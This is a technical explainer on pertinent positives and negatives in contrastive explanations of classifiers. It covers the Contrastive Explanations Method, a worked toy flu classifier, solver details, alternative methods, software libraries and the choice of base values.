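# Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives: explaining a classifier's decision by what is present and what is absent

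## Explaining a decision by what is present and what is absent

Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives explain why a classifier gave a particular input its class. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as images of digits into 0 to 9 or invoices into low, medium and high risk. A pertinent positive (PP) is a smallest part of the input that keeps the predicted class when all other features take the value that means "absent". A pertinent negative (PN) is a smallest addition to the input that changes the predicted class, so it must stay absent for the decision to stand. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrowed both terms from medicine and applied them to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*. A PP and a PN together make what they call a contrastive explanation, which always has the form "the input belongs to this class because these features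 are present and those are absent".

Most classifiers compute a prediction score for every class, which may be a probability or a number on no fixed scale, and output the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a change to the input makes the margin of the originally predicted class negative, another class now has a higher score and the decision changes.

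The more common way to explain a single decision is with attribution scores. An attribution score measures how much one feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to the prediction. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a coloured map of the picture. The map ranks the features but doesn't show whether the top few would have been enough on their own. Dhurandhar and colleagues also objected that most of these methods focus on what the input contains, when part of the reason for a decision may be what the input lacks.

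Dhurandhar and colleagues first illustrate the method with a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale digit images. The background is black, and a black pixel has the value zero, which counts as no signal. (The value that stands for "absent" is called the feature's base value, and the choice is less obvious for a salary or a colour photograph.) To find a pertinent positive, the method may only remove ink, meaning the pixels that aren't black. The pixels that remain in this example still look like a 3, and the network still classifies them as a 3 when everything else is black. To find a pertinent negative, the method may only add ink, and adding a short horizontal stroke at the top changes the network's classification to a 5. The network therefore classifies the original image as a 3 partly because that stroke is absent. Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran two attribution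 methods, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, on the same image, and neither highlighted the missing stroke.

### The medical origin of the terms

The 2018 paper cites only a popular article in *Medical Daily* for the medical usage, but doctors had been teaching the terms for decades. In *The Case Presentation* (1985), Kroenke advises medical students who are describing a patient aloud to colleagues to end the account of the present illness with the pertinent positives and negatives, which are symptoms and risks that bear on the main complaint "by their presence or absence". His example patient with angina reports fatigue and palpitations but no breathlessness or swelling. The patient also smokes and has diabetes, but does not have high blood pressure or high cholesterol.

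UMass Medical School teaches its first-year students that a pertinent positive is a symptom, risk factor or risk behaviour that the patient has and that is associated with the diseases that could explain the complaint. A pertinent negative is one that the patient does not have. Any patient lacks hundreds of symptoms, and listing them all would be useless. The absences worth reporting are those of symptoms the doctor would expect if the patient had one of the diseases still under consideration.

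Nierenberg (2017), in *The chief complaint driven medical history*, describes how emergency doctors identify pertinent positives and negatives. An experienced doctor thinks of several competing diagnoses on hearing the complaint, then looks for findings that make each more or less likely. If a patient has pain in the upper abdomen, the doctor asks early on about alcohol, because drinking often causes pancreatitis, and about breathlessness, because the pain may come from the heart.

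In Loyola University Chicago's exercise sheet *Pertinent Positives and Negatives*, students list the findings under each rival diagnosis. The example is a patient with one day of chest pain. For acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), the positives are pain behind the breastbone, pain spreading to the neck and a family history of coronary disease, while the negatives include no sweating and no link with exertion. For pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), the positives include relief on leaning forward, and the negative is that the doctor hears no friction rub. Each missing finding counts against the diagnosis it is listed under, and so in favour of the others. The same logic applies to a classifier, where a PN is something that would have supported a rival class, so its absence supports the class the classifier chose.

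In the 2018 paper's medical example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum (phlegm from the lungs) or chills. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills leads to a diagnosis of flu, so those two symptoms are the pertinent negatives.

The example is medically rough. The CDC's *Signs and Symptoms of Flu* lists chills as a symptom, and MedlinePlus lists fever, chills and a cough, usually with phlegm, for pneumonia. Sputum therefore helps to separate the two illnesses, but chills hardly do. The example also fits a little awkwardly with Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition of a pertinent positive as a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, because by their own account cough, cold and fever fit pneumonia just as well. The two statements are compatible only if "sufficient" means "sufficient while everything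 else is absent", which is how their method tests it.

Pertinence is also judged differently than in the clinic, where a doctor relies on knowledge of diseases. For a classifier, it depends only on the model's behaviour, so a feature is a PN if adding it changes the output, whether or not an expert would think it relevant.

### Fact and foil

A doctor who mentions the missing sputum is in effect explaining why the diagnosis is flu rather than pneumonia. Philosophers and psychologists studied such questions long before anyone asked them about neural networks. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys that literature for computer scientists. The first finding it lists is that people ask why P happened rather than Q, not simply why P happened. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990).

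The right answer depends on the foil, which often goes unstated. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael do it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed but, as Miller points out, not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained that equally well.

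Lipton's later paper, *Making a Difference*, describes what a good answer has to contain. When there is a famine in India, the drought may explain why it came this year rather than in other years, while the lack of food reserves may explain why it came in India rather than in other countries. Both caused the famine, but each explains only the contrast in which it made the difference. Similarly, suppose Smith has contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones has not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill, but only if Jones did not have untreated syphilis too. The drought and the syphilis are present in the fact and absent from the foil. India, however, lacked food reserves that the other countries had. A PN resembles those missing reserves in that the foil would have had it and the fact lacks it.

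Contrast also makes explanations shorter. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods, and follows Lipton in arguing that "it has six legs" fully answers why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider". The answer need not mention eyes, wings or stingers. The same answer would not explain why the program chose "beetle" rather than "bee", because bees also have six legs.

Not everyone agrees that all explanations work like this. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's objection that some why-questions have no hidden foil, as when someone is merely curious how a fact came about and wants the unbroken chain of causes. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan finds that philosophers of science are still divided and that some consider the whole dispute linguistic. The case for PNs doesn't require all explanations to work this way, only that people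 often have an alternative in mind. A classifier comes with a complete list of alternatives.

It is harder to know which alternative, or foil, the explanation should address. A user may ask only "why X?", and then, as Miller notes, the software has to infer the foil. Dhurandhar and colleagues avoid this problem by using whichever class the smallest addition reaches, which they call the "closest" class. They compare this to the way people identify each other. Steve is the tall man with long hair who does not wear glasses, and the glasses are worth mentioning because Bob is also tall and long-haired but does wear them. This method is simple, but it leaves the choice of foil to the classifier. Someone who wonders why a digit was not an 8 may be told about a stroke that would have made it a 5. The closest class may also be very different from the predicted one. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect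 PNs to matter most for similar classes, such as flu and pneumonia. Telling a microwave from an airplane would involve too many PNs for a reader to take in, and the PP alone would probably be enough.

The pertinent positive fits the philosophers' scheme less well. It has no particular foil, because the part of the input that remains must make the predicted class score higher than every other class. That makes it closer to an answer to the plain question "why P?". Arguably, only the pertinent negative is contrastive in Lipton's sense, although the 2018 paper uses the term for both.

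With only two classes, there is no need to choose a foil, because there is just one candidate. But the distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations, which is clear with several classes, becomes less clear. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against confusing contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, with counterfactual ones, which explore what small change to the input would lead to a different outcome.

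### A small flu classifier

A two-class case is still the easiest place to see a PP and a PN at work. Take a classifier with the classes "flu" and "not flu" and four features: cough, fever, sputum and chills. Each feature runs from 0, its base value, to 1. The margin for "flu" is

m = −1 + 1 × cough + 2 × fever − 2.5 × sputum − 1.5 × chills

and the classifier outputs "flu" when m exceeds 0 and "not flu" otherwise. The weights are invented and have no medical standing; chills count against flu here only to match the 2018 example. The −1 at the front means that a person with no symptoms at all gets "not flu".

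The patient has a cough and a fever (both 1) but no sputum or chills (both 0). The margin is −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, so the class is "flu". If each feature can only be 0 or 1, there are few enough combinations to check by hand.

| Features present | m | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, fever (the patient) | 2 | flu |
| None | −1 | not flu |
| Cough | 0 | not flu |
| Fever | 1 | flu |
| Cough, fever, chills | 0.5 | flu |
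| Cough, fever, sputum | −0.5 | not flu |
| Cough, fever, sputum, chills | −2 | not flu |

To find the PP, we remove symptoms from those the patient has. Cough alone gives a margin m of 0, which fails because m must exceed 0. Fever alone gives 1 and keeps the class. Cough and fever together also keep it, but the cough is unnecessary, so the PP is fever. To find the PN, we keep the cough and fever and add symptoms. Adding chills lowers the margin to 0.5, which leaves the class unchanged. Adding sputum instead lowers it to −0.5 and flips the class. Adding both also flips it, but the chills are unnecessary, so the PN is sputum. The contrastive explanation is that the patient has "flu" because fever is present and sputum is absent.

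A doctor presenting this patient would surely have mentioned the cough, and probably the lack of chills. The cough added 1 to the margin, and chills would have subtracted 1.5. The explanation omits both because a PP and a PN depend on where the margin crosses zero. The cough is not needed to keep the margin above zero, and chills could not push it below.

A slightly stricter classifier can change the explanation for the same patient. Suppose the constant is −2 instead of −1 and the weights stay the same. The patient's margin falls to 1, so the class is still "flu". Fever alone gives a margin of 0, which is no longer enough, so the PP becomes cough and fever together. Adding chills alone lowers the patient's margin to −0.5, and adding sputum alone lowers it to −1.5, so either one flips the class. The patient therefore has two PNs of one feature each, which is why the definition uses "a" smallest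 addition rather than "the" smallest.

In the original classifier, too, fever is sufficient only while sputum and chills stay at zero. In the stricter, logical sense of "sufficient", fever would have to guarantee the class whatever values the other features took. Nobody can check every combination of pixel values in an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, each in many shades of grey, so Dhurandhar and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem.

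## The original algorithm for neural networks

Dhurandhar and colleagues call their method the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). It lets each feature take any value in its range, not only 0 or 1 as in the flu example. CEM can then search the way programmers train neural networks: compute which small change to the numbers would lower a cost, make that change, and repeat. For this it needs the network's gradients, meaning how fast each class score changes as each input value changes. (Later versions estimate them from the model's outputs alone.)

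CEM runs two separate searches for each input, one for a PN and one for a PP. In both, CEM looks for a list of numbers called δ (delta), one per feature. In the PN search, CEM adds δ to the original input x₀, so the classifier receives x₀ + δ. In the PP search, δ is the part of the input that CEM keeps, and the classifier receives δ alone.

### The cost function for a pertinent negative

To find a PN, CEM looks for the δ with the lowest value of

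c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term falls as the classifier's prediction moves towards another class. The second and third keep the addition small, and the last keeps the resulting input realistic. The numbers c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

The loss f is the margin of the original class with a lower limit:

f(δ) = max(score of the original class − highest other score, −κ)

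with both scores computed for x₀ + δ. *CEM MNIST.ipynb*, an example notebook for an open-source library from IBM researchers, shows a handwritten digit that a network scores at 19.4 for "3" and 14.4 for "5", the runner-up. The loss therefore starts at about 5. It falls as the added ink brings the two scores together, and it reaches 0 when they are equal. The confidence parameter κ (kappa) determines how far beyond that point the loss goes on falling. With κ = 0 there is nothing more to gain once another class has caught up, while with κ = 2 the loss keeps falling until another class leads by 2. A function of this shape, a slope that ends in a flat stretch, is a hinge loss.

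The two size penalties together form what statisticians call an elastic net. The term ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The first term penalises every unit of change equally, which favours concentrating the change on the most influential features and leaving the rest at exactly zero. Because the second term penalises small changes to a feature very little and large ones heavily, it favours spreading the change over several features. A higher β gives more weight to the first term.

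AE is an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on images of digits reconstructs digits well and other images badly, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction indicates how unlike a digit the image is. Dhurandhar and colleagues used an autoencoder that compresses each 28-by-28-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid. They set γ to 0 for their brain-scan data, which contained too few examples to train a good autoencoder, and for their invoice data, where they didn't need one because they considered every permitted combination of values reasonable.

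When CEM searches for a PN, it considers only changes δ that add ink. It enforces this restriction through the set of allowed δ, not through the cost function. CEM adapts adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that make a classifier go wrong and may add and delete at the same time. Without the restriction, the result would no longer identify something whose absence matters.

### The cost function for a pertinent positive

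The PP search uses almost the same formula:

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

Here f has the opposite sign. It is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class, both computed for δ alone, again with −κ as the lower limit. The loss falls as the original class's score rises relative to the highest other score. The set of permitted δ again enforces the restriction, and it lets the search dim ink as well as remove it.

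For a PP, δ is the part of the input that remains, so the size penalties apply to the features CEM keeps. A pixel at half its original brightness receives a smaller penalty than the same pixel at full brightness, so CEM tends to weaken the features it keeps as well as remove others. But the definition of a PP as a smallest part of the input suggests that each feature is either kept unchanged or removed.

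### The flu patient with continuous values

The flu classifier is simple enough that the optimal answers can be calculated exactly. The patient's cough and fever are both at their maximum of 1, so a PN can add only sputum and chills. The classification has a margin of 2, and the class changes when 2.5 × sputum + 1.5 × chills reaches 2. If κ is 0, there is no autoencoder, and c is large enough to force the change of class, the optimal PN adds the amounts on that boundary that minimize β × (sputum + chills) + sputum² + chills².

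At the best point, removing a little more margin must cost the same whichever symptom does it. The next bit of sputum costs β + 2 × sputum and removes 2.5 of margin per unit, while the next bit of chills costs β + 2 × chills and removes 1.5. So

(β + 2 × sputum) / 2.5 = (β + 2 × chills) / 1.5

With β = 0.1, the value that Dhurandhar and colleagues used, this gives about 0.60 sputum and 0.34 chills.

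The PP calculation works the same way. What remains of the cough and fever must satisfy cough + 2 × fever = 1, which is where the margin crosses zero, and the cheapest combination is 0.41 fever and 0.18 cough. (The classifier outputs "flu" only when the margin exceeds 0, so the true values are a hair higher.)

| β | PN | PP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | sputum 0.60, chills 0.34 | fever 0.41, cough 0.18 |
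| 1 | sputum 0.68, chills 0.21 | fever 0.50 |
| 2.4 | sputum 0.80 | fever 0.50 |

When each symptom could only be 0 or 1, the PN was sputum and the PP was fever. The continuous version gives the same features only if β is high enough. The cough drops out at β = 1 and the chills at β = 2.4. At β = 0.1 the explanation includes chills, even though no amount of chills could change this patient's class without sputum. This happens because of how the cost function measures the size of a change. Its value is 0.56 for adding 0.60 sputum and 0.34 chills, but 0.72 for adding 0.80 sputum alone. A user who sees only the names of the features can therefore get a different explanation when β changes, although β has nothing to do with the classifier.

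The values are also hard to interpret when a feature is binary. A pixel can be at half brightness, but a value of 0.5 means little for a feature that only records whether a patient has a fever.

### How the solver works

Most classifiers are too complicated for this kind of algebra, so CEM approaches the answer in steps. It uses a method called projected FISTA, short for "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm". Ordinary gradient descent has trouble with the sum of absolute values, because that term has a sharp corner at zero, and it rarely leaves a feature at exactly zero. FISTA deals with that term separately. Each iteration has four parts:

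1. **Gradient step.** The solver computes the gradient of everything in the cost function except the β term and moves each number in δ a little way downhill.
2. **Shrinkage.** It moves each number towards zero by β, and sets it to exactly zero if it was within β of zero already.
3. **Projection.** It moves any number that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
4. **Momentum.** It continues a little further in the direction of the latest change, and projects again. The extra distance is k/(k + 3) of that change, where k is the number of the iteration, so there is no momentum at first and nearly full momentum later.

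The next iteration computes its gradient at the point the momentum step reached. The step size starts at 0.01 and decreases slowly.

In the flu example with c = 10 and β = 0.1, the PN search starts with no sputum and no chills. The first gradient step adds 0.01 × 10 × 2.5 = 0.25 sputum and 0.01 × 10 × 1.5 = 0.15 chills. Shrinkage takes 0.1 off each and leaves 0.15 and 0.05. Three more iterations are enough to change the class:

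| Iteration | Sputum | Chills | Margin for "flu" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.23 | −0.06 |

This shrinkage is stronger than the cost function implies. Standard FISTA subtracts β times the step size, which here would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Dhurandhar and colleagues' formula subtracts β itself, as does the code in Seldon's Python library Alibi (*Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*). A β of 0.1 therefore acts like a β of 10. If the iterations in the flu example continued, chills would gradually fall back to zero. Near the boundary, the loss raises the symptom values only in some iterations, while shrinkage lowers them in every iteration, and for chills the decreases would outweigh the increases.

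### Choosing c and the final answer

The right value of c is not known in advance. If c is too low, the size penalties dominate and the class never changes. If it is too high, the search returns a larger change than necessary. Dhurandhar and colleagues start with c = 0.1 and run nine rounds of 1,000 iterations each. If the loss never reaches 0 in a round, they multiply c by ten for the next round. If it does, they get the new value by averaging. In Seldon's version, the new value is halfway between the highest c that has failed and the lowest that has worked.

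For the flu patient, the first round, with c = 0.1, fails because each gradient step adds only 0.0025 sputum, which shrinkage immediately removes. The second round, with c = 1, fails for the same reason, and the third, with c = 10, succeeds. Seldon's rule then tries c = 5.5. At that value, the gradient step for chills is about 0.08, less than the 0.1 that shrinkage removes, so only sputum appears, and the class changes when sputum reaches 0.8. This explanation has different features from the one found with c = 10.

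To choose between them, CEM takes all the iterations, from every round, where the loss reached 0 and returns the one with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². The fourth iteration above scores 0.62 by this measure and sputum alone scores at least 0.72, so the PN that CEM returns for the flu patient includes chills. The autoencoder term affects which candidates the search produces, but not which of them CEM returns.

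Requiring a loss of 0 makes sense when κ = 0, because the loss can't go any lower. With a larger κ, the lowest possible loss is −κ, and the loss equals 0 only when two classes have exactly the same score. An iteration almost never produces such a tie, and a tie doesn't meet the margin the user asked for. Seldon's code avoids this problem by adding κ to the margin and using 0 as the lower limit, so a loss of 0 always means the candidate meets the requirement. A higher κ produces larger explanations. With κ = 1, the flu patient's margin must fall to −1, and the lowest-cost PN grows to 0.89 sputum and 0.51 chills.

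The selection rule also explains one result in the 2018 paper. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran each PP through the classifier on its own, and each PN together with the original input. They report that the explanations were "100% effective" on all three datasets, meaning that the PPs always kept the class and the PNs always changed it. CEM discards any candidate that fails this test, so every explanation it returns must pass. At most, the result shows that the search always found an explanation that passed. It is not evidence that the explanations were as small as possible or that they made sense to anyone.

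Some inputs have no PN. Suppose a patient has sputum and chills but no cough or fever. The flu classifier outputs "not flu", and adding a full cough and a full fever only raises the margin to −2, so no addition changes the class. In such cases Seldon's code logs a warning that it found no PN and returns an explanation without one.

### Results on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 60,000 digits. It classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. They then ran CEM twice on a selection of digits, once without the autoencoder (γ = 0) and once with it (γ = 100).

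Without the autoencoder, the PPs could be very small. For one image of a 2, a small piece of the tail was enough for the network to output "2" when everything else was black. With the autoencoder, the PP had a much thicker tail and included more of the vertical curve. The autoencoder also made the PNs much more pronounced, including the horizontal line that turns a 4 into a 9 and the loop that turns a 1 into a 6. When CEM turned a 0 into an 8, the version with the autoencoder added pixels to the lower loop so that the two holes were closer in size.

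Dhurandhar and colleagues consider the autoencoder versions easier to interpret, and say the classifier's confidence is the same for both. Judging by their descriptions, the autoencoder versions do seem easier to interpret, because a 2 is much easier to recognise from a thick tail and a curve than from a fragment. But they also note that the PPs with the autoencoder contain all the pixels of the PPs without it, plus others. If the smaller set already keeps the class, the extra pixels are unnecessary, like the cough in the flu example. They make the image look more like the digits that the autoencoder has learned, but reveal little about what the classifier needs.

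The small fragment may be more informative for checking the network, because a network that outputs "2" for a piece of a tail relies on much less than a person would. The autoencoder makes this harder to notice. The evidence for either version is also limited to example images, with no count of how often the autoencoder helped and no survey of which digits readers found clearer.

### One answer among several

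For the flu classifier, the cost function is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point that any downhill path eventually reaches. The score of a neural network rises and falls irregularly, so the cost function can have many separate low points. Which one the solver reaches depends on where it starts and how large its steps are. CEM therefore returns the smallest PP or PN that its search found, and a smaller one may exist.

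Even when the objective function is convex, there may be several valid explanations, and CEM returns only one. The stricter flu classifier, with a constant of −2, had two PNs, sputum alone and chills alone. With continuous values and β = 0.1, the PN that minimizes the objective is 0.30 sputum plus 0.16 chills. For β of 1.2 or more, it is 0.40 sputum. No value of β produces chills alone, because sputum lowers the margin more per unit. A patient therefore won't learn from CEM whether chills alone would have changed the diagnosis.

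The effects of c, β and κ also depend on the type of score. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the network's raw scores for MNIST, while Seldon's code is written for probabilities. For the digit that scored 19.4 for "3" and 14.4 for "5", the raw margin is about 5, but the difference in probability is about 0.99. A κ of 2 is therefore modest for raw scores but impossible to reach with probabilities, because they can't differ by more than 1.

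Seldon's *CEM*, the documentation page for the method, reports that the paper's default values worked well on simple examples and recommends testing their robustness for other applications. A sensible test would be to run CEM with several values of β and c and see which features appear every time. For the flu patient, those would be sputum and fever, but not cough or chills.

### Restoring the kept values

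Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, object that CEM has no theoretical guarantees and that its explanations can be highly sensitive to the penalties. They don't measure this sensitivity, but the flu example shows how it can arise. They also point out that many users of simpler classifiers have too little data to train an autoencoder. Their alternative is for classifiers whose mathematical form makes the problem easier, and it computes a PP in two phases.

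The first phase looks for the part of the input with the smallest sum of absolute values that still gets the original class. Keeping the class is a fixed requirement rather than one term in a sum, so there is no c or β to choose. In the flu example, this phase keeps only 0.5 fever. The second phase leaves the removed features at zero and moves the others as close to their original values as possible without changing the class. Fever returns to 1, where the margin is 1 and the class is still "flu". The PP is now "fever", as in the version with symptoms of 0 or 1.

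The flu example needs limits that keep each feature between zero and its original value. The formula for the first phase doesn't include them, although Artelt and Hammer note that users can add them. Without these limits, the first phase would choose a sputum value of −0.4, even though the patient has no sputum and a negative amount is impossible. It would do so because sputum has the largest weight and a negative amount of it counts in favour of flu.

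For linear classifiers, both phases are linear programs, which standard software solves exactly and quickly. Artelt and Hammer describe a simpler exact method for the case where each feature must keep its original value or become zero. It ranks the features by how much each contributes to the margin, then adds them from the top until the margin is positive. For the flu patient, fever contributes 2 and cough 1. With a constant of −1, fever alone gives a margin of 1, which is enough. With the stricter constant of −2, fever only brings the margin to 0, so the method adds cough too.

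Artelt and Hammer tested the two phases on four standard datasets with three types of classifier: logistic regression, which is linear; quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which has curved boundaries between classes; and GLVQ, which assigns an input to the class of the most similar stored example. They rescaled every feature so that its average was zero. The table shows results for two of the datasets. "Distance" is the total difference between the kept features and their original values. All figures are averages.

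| Data and classifier | Features | Kept in PP | Kept in PP and changed in PN | Distance after phase 1 | Distance after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, logistic regression | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Wine, QDA | 13 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.54 | 0.45 |
| Wine, GLVQ | 13 | 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer, QDA | 30 | 12.62 | 12.62 | 9.42 | 0.61 |
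| Breast cancer, GLVQ | 30 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

The second phase usually brings the kept features much closer to their original values. For the wine data with QDA, the distance fell from 3.54 to 0.45. The second phase made no difference for the breast cancer data with logistic regression or GLVQ, which Artelt and Hammer attribute to badly chosen classifier settings. With logistic regression, the two-phase PPs had as few features as those from the exact method on all four datasets.

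Artelt and Hammer argue that a PP and a PN are less informative if they involve the same features, and they describe the overlap in their results as relatively small. Their results don't support this description for two of the three classifiers. With logistic regression, the PP contains one feature, and the PN changes that same feature. With QDA, the overlap also equals the number of features in the PP on all four datasets. Only GLVQ sometimes produced PPs and PNs with little in common. The overlap is probably partly due to their use of counterfactual explanations as PNs. These may move a feature in either direction, so the searches for PPs and PNs can both pick the most influential features. If a PN may only add missing features, and each feature is either present or absent, the PP and PN can't overlap.

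A PP can also be empty, which happens when the classifier assigns the original class even with every feature at zero. Everyone the flu classifier labels "not flu" has an empty PP, since a person with no symptoms gets that label too. CEM has the same problem when κ = 0. A digit classifier has to assign even an all-black image to some digit, and any image of that digit then has an empty PP. Artelt and Hammer suggest reporting only the PN in such cases, or requiring the PP to keep certain features. They left these inputs out of their experiments.

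They also examined the smallest PPs for a linear classifier on a set of handwritten digits. These PPs often needed very few pixels, or none, and didn't resemble digits. They fixed this by requiring the PP to lie in a region where examples are common according to a statistical model of the training data, which serves a similar purpose to the autoencoder in CEM. The resulting PPs looked plausible, but the method no longer includes a term to keep the remaining values close to the originals.

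### Available software

The main implementations of CEM are old. AI Explainability 360, the IBM library with the notebook about the digit 3, still requires Python 3.6 for CEM in version 0.3.0, while most of its other methods run on Python 3.10. In 2023 users reported on the project's page, Trusted-AI's *Issues*, that a TensorFlow module was missing and asked for an upgrade to a newer TensorFlow version. (TensorFlow is the software library that runs the neural networks.)

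Alibi is somewhat easier to install. Its latest release, according to Seldon's *Algorithms for monitoring and explaining machine learning models*, is 0.9.6, from April 2024. Seldon's release notes, *v0.9.6 (2024-04-18)* (2024), record a change in January 2024 from the permissive Apache licence to the Business Source License, which companies should check before using the library in a product. The CEM code runs in TensorFlow's version 1 compatibility mode. It explains one input at a time, and the documentation recommends it for images and for tables without categorical features such as country or occupation. Seldon warns that the first set of parameters stays in force for the rest of the session, even in a new explainer, unless the user clears TensorFlow's memory. This can mislead anyone comparing settings. A third version is part of Salesforce's OmniXAI library, and Salesforce's *Contrastive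 explanation on MNIST (Tensorflow)* demonstrates it on the same digits.

Alibi stops with an error if the user hasn't specified the base values. It can instead use the median or mean of each feature in the training data, but Seldon calls this naive and advises using knowledge of the subject to choose values that carry no information.

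## Deciding what counts as an absent feature

The flu classifier has an obvious base value for each feature, because 0 means the patient doesn't have the symptom. Most data have no such value. A person always has some age and some income, and every pixel of a colour photo has some colour. Someone has to decide which value means "absent", and the decision changes the PP and the PN.

Suppose a hospital counts a feature as absent when it has the value typical of patients on this ward. A PP search can then change features only to their typical values, and a PN search can change them only away from those values. The same patient as before has a cough and a fever but no sputum or chills, and each symptom is either 0 or 1.

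| Typical patient on the ward | Class of the typical patient | PP | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | not flu | fever | sputum |
| Fever only | flu | empty | sputum, or losing the fever |
| Sputum only | not flu | fever and no sputum | none |

On the fever ward, the typical patient already gets the label "flu", so the pertinent positive is empty. Losing the fever counts as an addition there because it takes the patient further from the norm. On the sputum ward, the lack of sputum is unusual and becomes part of the pertinent positive. The patient has no pertinent negative on that ward, because their cough, fever and sputum values already differ from the typical ones and adding chills alone doesn't change the class.

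### Why zero fails for colour images

In an MNIST image, raising a pixel's value always adds ink. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain why this doesn't carry over to colour photos, where the background can be any colour. If an object is darker than its background, such as a dark mole on pale skin, raising its pixel values makes it fade into the background, even though this is an addition under CEM's rule. Raising a pixel's red, green and blue values can also produce images that nobody can interpret.

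In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues had already suggested a different base value for colour images, the median or most common pixel value in the image. Any change away from that value would count as adding signal. This might work for a small mole, where the most common colour is probably that of the skin. It would fail for a mole that fills most of the picture, because the mole's own colour would count as "no signal". A photo of a face contains skin, hair, clothes and a wall, and no single colour represents the absence of signal for all of them.

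Researchers who work on attribution scores have the same problem. Many of their methods compare the input with a "baseline", a complete set of base values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the zero baseline as the default in many implementations but often a bad choice, since black pixels are themselves features of an image. The average of the training data can also be a poor baseline. For ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the average is a uniform grey image, which does not resemble a typical photo.

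### When the blank input already has the predicted class

A blank input has every feature at its base value, as in an all-black MNIST image. Choosing another base value doesn't rule out empty PPs, because the classifier gives the new blank input a class too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave a standard ImageNet classifier images made entirely of filler, testing eight kinds. For most of them, the classifier confidently predicted a class. A network trained only on photographs may treat a grey rectangle as evidence for some class, even though it looks empty to a person.

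If an input is in a different class from the blank input, its pertinent positive needs enough evidence to overcome the blank input's margin. The size of a pertinent positive therefore depends partly on how far the blank input is from the decision boundary, and a difference in size between pertinent positives for two classes may have little to do with the inputs themselves.

Luss and colleagues' results for skin lesions show this. They divided each image into 200 superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels) and looked for the fewest patches that kept the class. A PP contained about 67 patches on average, but the PPs for nevus, the ordinary harmless mole, contained only one. Luss and colleagues attribute this to a heavy bias towards nevus in the dataset. A classifier with such a bias outputs "nevus" on hardly any evidence, so the single patch reflects the training data more than the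 mole. One patch may also be the least their procedure can return, because it adds patches in order of importance until the class is right.

A milder version of the problem appears in their results for faces. The PPs for smiling faces include part of the smile, while those for faces that aren't smiling leave out the mouth. The classifier evidently outputs "not smiling" when no mouth is visible, which is reasonable, but the PP then omits the part of the face a person would look at first.

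Luss and colleagues suggest using very small PPs to find classifiers that need too little relevant information and shouldn't be trusted. This is a good use of PPs, but a PP can also be small because the blank input was already in the class or close to it. Running the classifier on the blank input can distinguish the two cases. If it puts the blank input in another class by a wide margin, and adding two patches is still enough to change the decision, the classifier relies on very little information.

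Artelt and Hammer's remedy of reporting only the PN doesn't help if there is no PN either. For example, a patient with a cough, a fever and sputum has a margin of −0.5, so the class is "not flu". With zero as the base value, the PP is empty, as it is for everyone in that class. The only symptom left to add is chills, which lowers the margin further, so there is no PN. The contrastive explanation is therefore empty, although the sputum is plainly the reason for the decision.

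Another remedy is to raise κ, the minimum margin by which the PP must favour the predicted class. On the fever ward, the blank input has a margin of 1 for "flu". If the minimum is 1.5, the PP has to include the first patient's cough, which raises the margin to 2. The PP is no longer empty, but it now explains why the classifier favours flu by at least 1.5 rather than why it chose flu.

### Base values for tables

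Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, adapted CEM to tables with columns such as income, date or job category. Their method, MACEM, also works for models that users can query but not inspect. The method needs a base value for every feature. Ideally the user supplies these values; otherwise, MACEM uses the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones.

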